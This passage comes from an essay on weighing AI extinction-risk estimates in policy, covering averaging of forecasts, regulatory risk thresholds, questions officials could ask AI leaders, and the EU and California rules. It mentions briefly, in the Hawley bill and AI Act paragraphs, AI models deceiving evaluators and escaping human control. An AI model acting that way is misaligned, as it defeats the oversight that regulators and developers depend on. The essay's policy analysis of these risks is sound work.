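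An official who can't decide whom to believe could average the estimates. In a plain average of a leader's 10% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, the leader's estimate needs just over 6% of the weight to bring the result to the 1% threshold. In an average of log-odds, it needs about 29%. The plain average is the right one if the official thinks one side is correct but is unsure which, because the expected loss then depends on the plain average. So even a policymaker who mostly trusts the superforecasters could have reason to buy a cheap precaution.

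The other numbers in the formula matter just as much. If the measure removes a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. The estimate and the loss also have to describe the same event. If 1,000 units is the loss from AI killing more than a tenth of humanity, the relevant superforecaster estimate is 2.13%, which is above the original 1% threshold, so the cheap measure is worth buying after all.

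The size of the loss is the most disputed of these numbers. If extinction counts as a loss of a million units, because it also prevents all future lives, the threshold for the cheap measure falls to 0.001%, and the superforecasters' estimate exceeds it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. If the loss is large enough, any probability above zero justifies almost any measure, so the estimate no longer affects the decision.

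The example also leaves out the benefits of AI, which a pause or ban would delay or prevent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) includes them in an economic model of what a hypothetical planner acting for all of humanity would do. In this model, the planner would pay a lot to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer not to build transformative AI at all if the risk can't be brought to zero. The preference for not building it no longer holds if greater wealth can keep improving people's lives without limit, because the gains if AI goes well can then outweigh the chance of extinction. The planner would still spend heavily on safety in that case.

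### Risks that regulators tolerate elsewhere

Lovkush's *A pause on superintelligent AI* quotes a remark from the January debate in the Lords that even a 1% risk would be "unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry". Regulators in both industries work with much smaller numbers. Safety guidance for large airliners accepts a failure that would destroy the aircraft only if engineers expect it less than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, whose guidelines have also shaped nuclear regulation, has long treated a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most that an industrial hazard should impose on any member of the public. It regards 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

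Hubinger's minimum of 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, or 100 times the British upper limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is within the limit but about 50 times the broadly acceptable level. The limit, however, is for one person's risk of death, not for the risk of everyone dying at once. By these standards, even the superforecasters' skeptical estimate would justify looking for affordable ways to reduce the risk.

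Engineers can support the aviation and nuclear figures by testing parts and counting failures, which nobody can do for p(doom). But an aircraft manufacturer that couldn't estimate the risk would not get permission to carry passengers. When the risk is unknown, aviation rules put the burden of proof on the company, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would put it on the regulator. People who agree that nobody knows the probability can still disagree about AI policy because they disagree about who bears that burden. Grounding an unsafe aircraft also removes the danger to a country's own passengers, but a country that stops its own AI labs may still face a catastrophe caused by another country's labs.

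### What could officials ask for instead?

An official who wants to learn more than "25%" could ask AI leaders for several other things.

| Request | What it would reveal | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A defined event and deadline | whether two leaders really disagree | which of them is right |
| Reasons and evidence | facts that outsiders can check | how the leader turns them into a percentage |
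| Estimates with and without a policy | which measures the leader thinks would help | whether he prefers measures that hurt his rivals |
| Near-term warning signs | what would change his mind | the long-run danger, if calm and worried people expect the same signs |
| Forecasts that someone will score | how well he predicts AI progress | how well he judges its dangers |
| Anonymous staff estimates | gaps between executives and staff | mistakes that the whole company shares |
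| Statements under legal liability | facts the company might prefer to hide | beliefs that are sincere but wrong |

The first and third requests take almost no effort. A senator could ask for the probability that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity before 2037, first if the law stays as it is and then if labs need a license to release their most capable models. The senator could send the question in advance and ask for a written answer, as is the practice in structured elicitation. In May 2025, Altman and three other executives urged senators to take a hands-off approach, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*. Two conditional estimates from Altman would have shown whether he thought that approach was safer or merely better for American industry.

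Near-term warning signs are useful only if people who disagree about the danger also disagree about how likely the signs are, and in the tournament they mostly agreed. An official could ask a worried leader and a calm one to name an event that might happen within two years and to which they give different odds. Narayanan and Kapoor support this kind of forecasting, as long as the event is unambiguous and matters outside a benchmark.

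Anonymous surveys of staff might have helped at NASA, where engineers estimated a much higher risk than managers did. An outside body would have to run such a survey, since employees may not trust their employer to protect their identities. In a small safety team, a few details could identify someone. The answers would also be far from independent of one another.

Some legislators are already asking for evidence instead of opinions. In September 2025, U.S. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which has one Republican and one Democratic cosponsor, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025). The bill would set up a federal testing program to give Congress "comprehensive empirical evaluations and risk assessments" of whether AI could escape human control. Tests can show that a model deceives its evaluators but not how likely that is to end in catastrophe,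 so Congress would still have to rely on someone's judgement to estimate that probability.

The European Union and California already require some of this information. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that build the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. Companies can comply by following a code of practice, which lists loss of control as one of these risks. The code calls for estimates of the probability and severity of harm, but allows companies to give them in words. It also calls for forecasts of when companies will build a model that reaches a higher level of risk than their existing ones, along with their assumptions. Those forecasts could eventually show how well calibrated a company is, but most of the detail goes to regulators and may never become public.

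California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they assess catastrophic risk, and report serious safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. A company could comply fully by describing risks of that size without mentioning extinction.

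Neither law requires a chief executive to state a p(doom), and heavier liability for false statements would not necessarily produce a better estimate. Anthropic's prospectus carried heavy liability, so its lawyers used cautious wording and gave no probability. Liability works better for facts that a court can check, such as whether a model failed a test and when the company found out.
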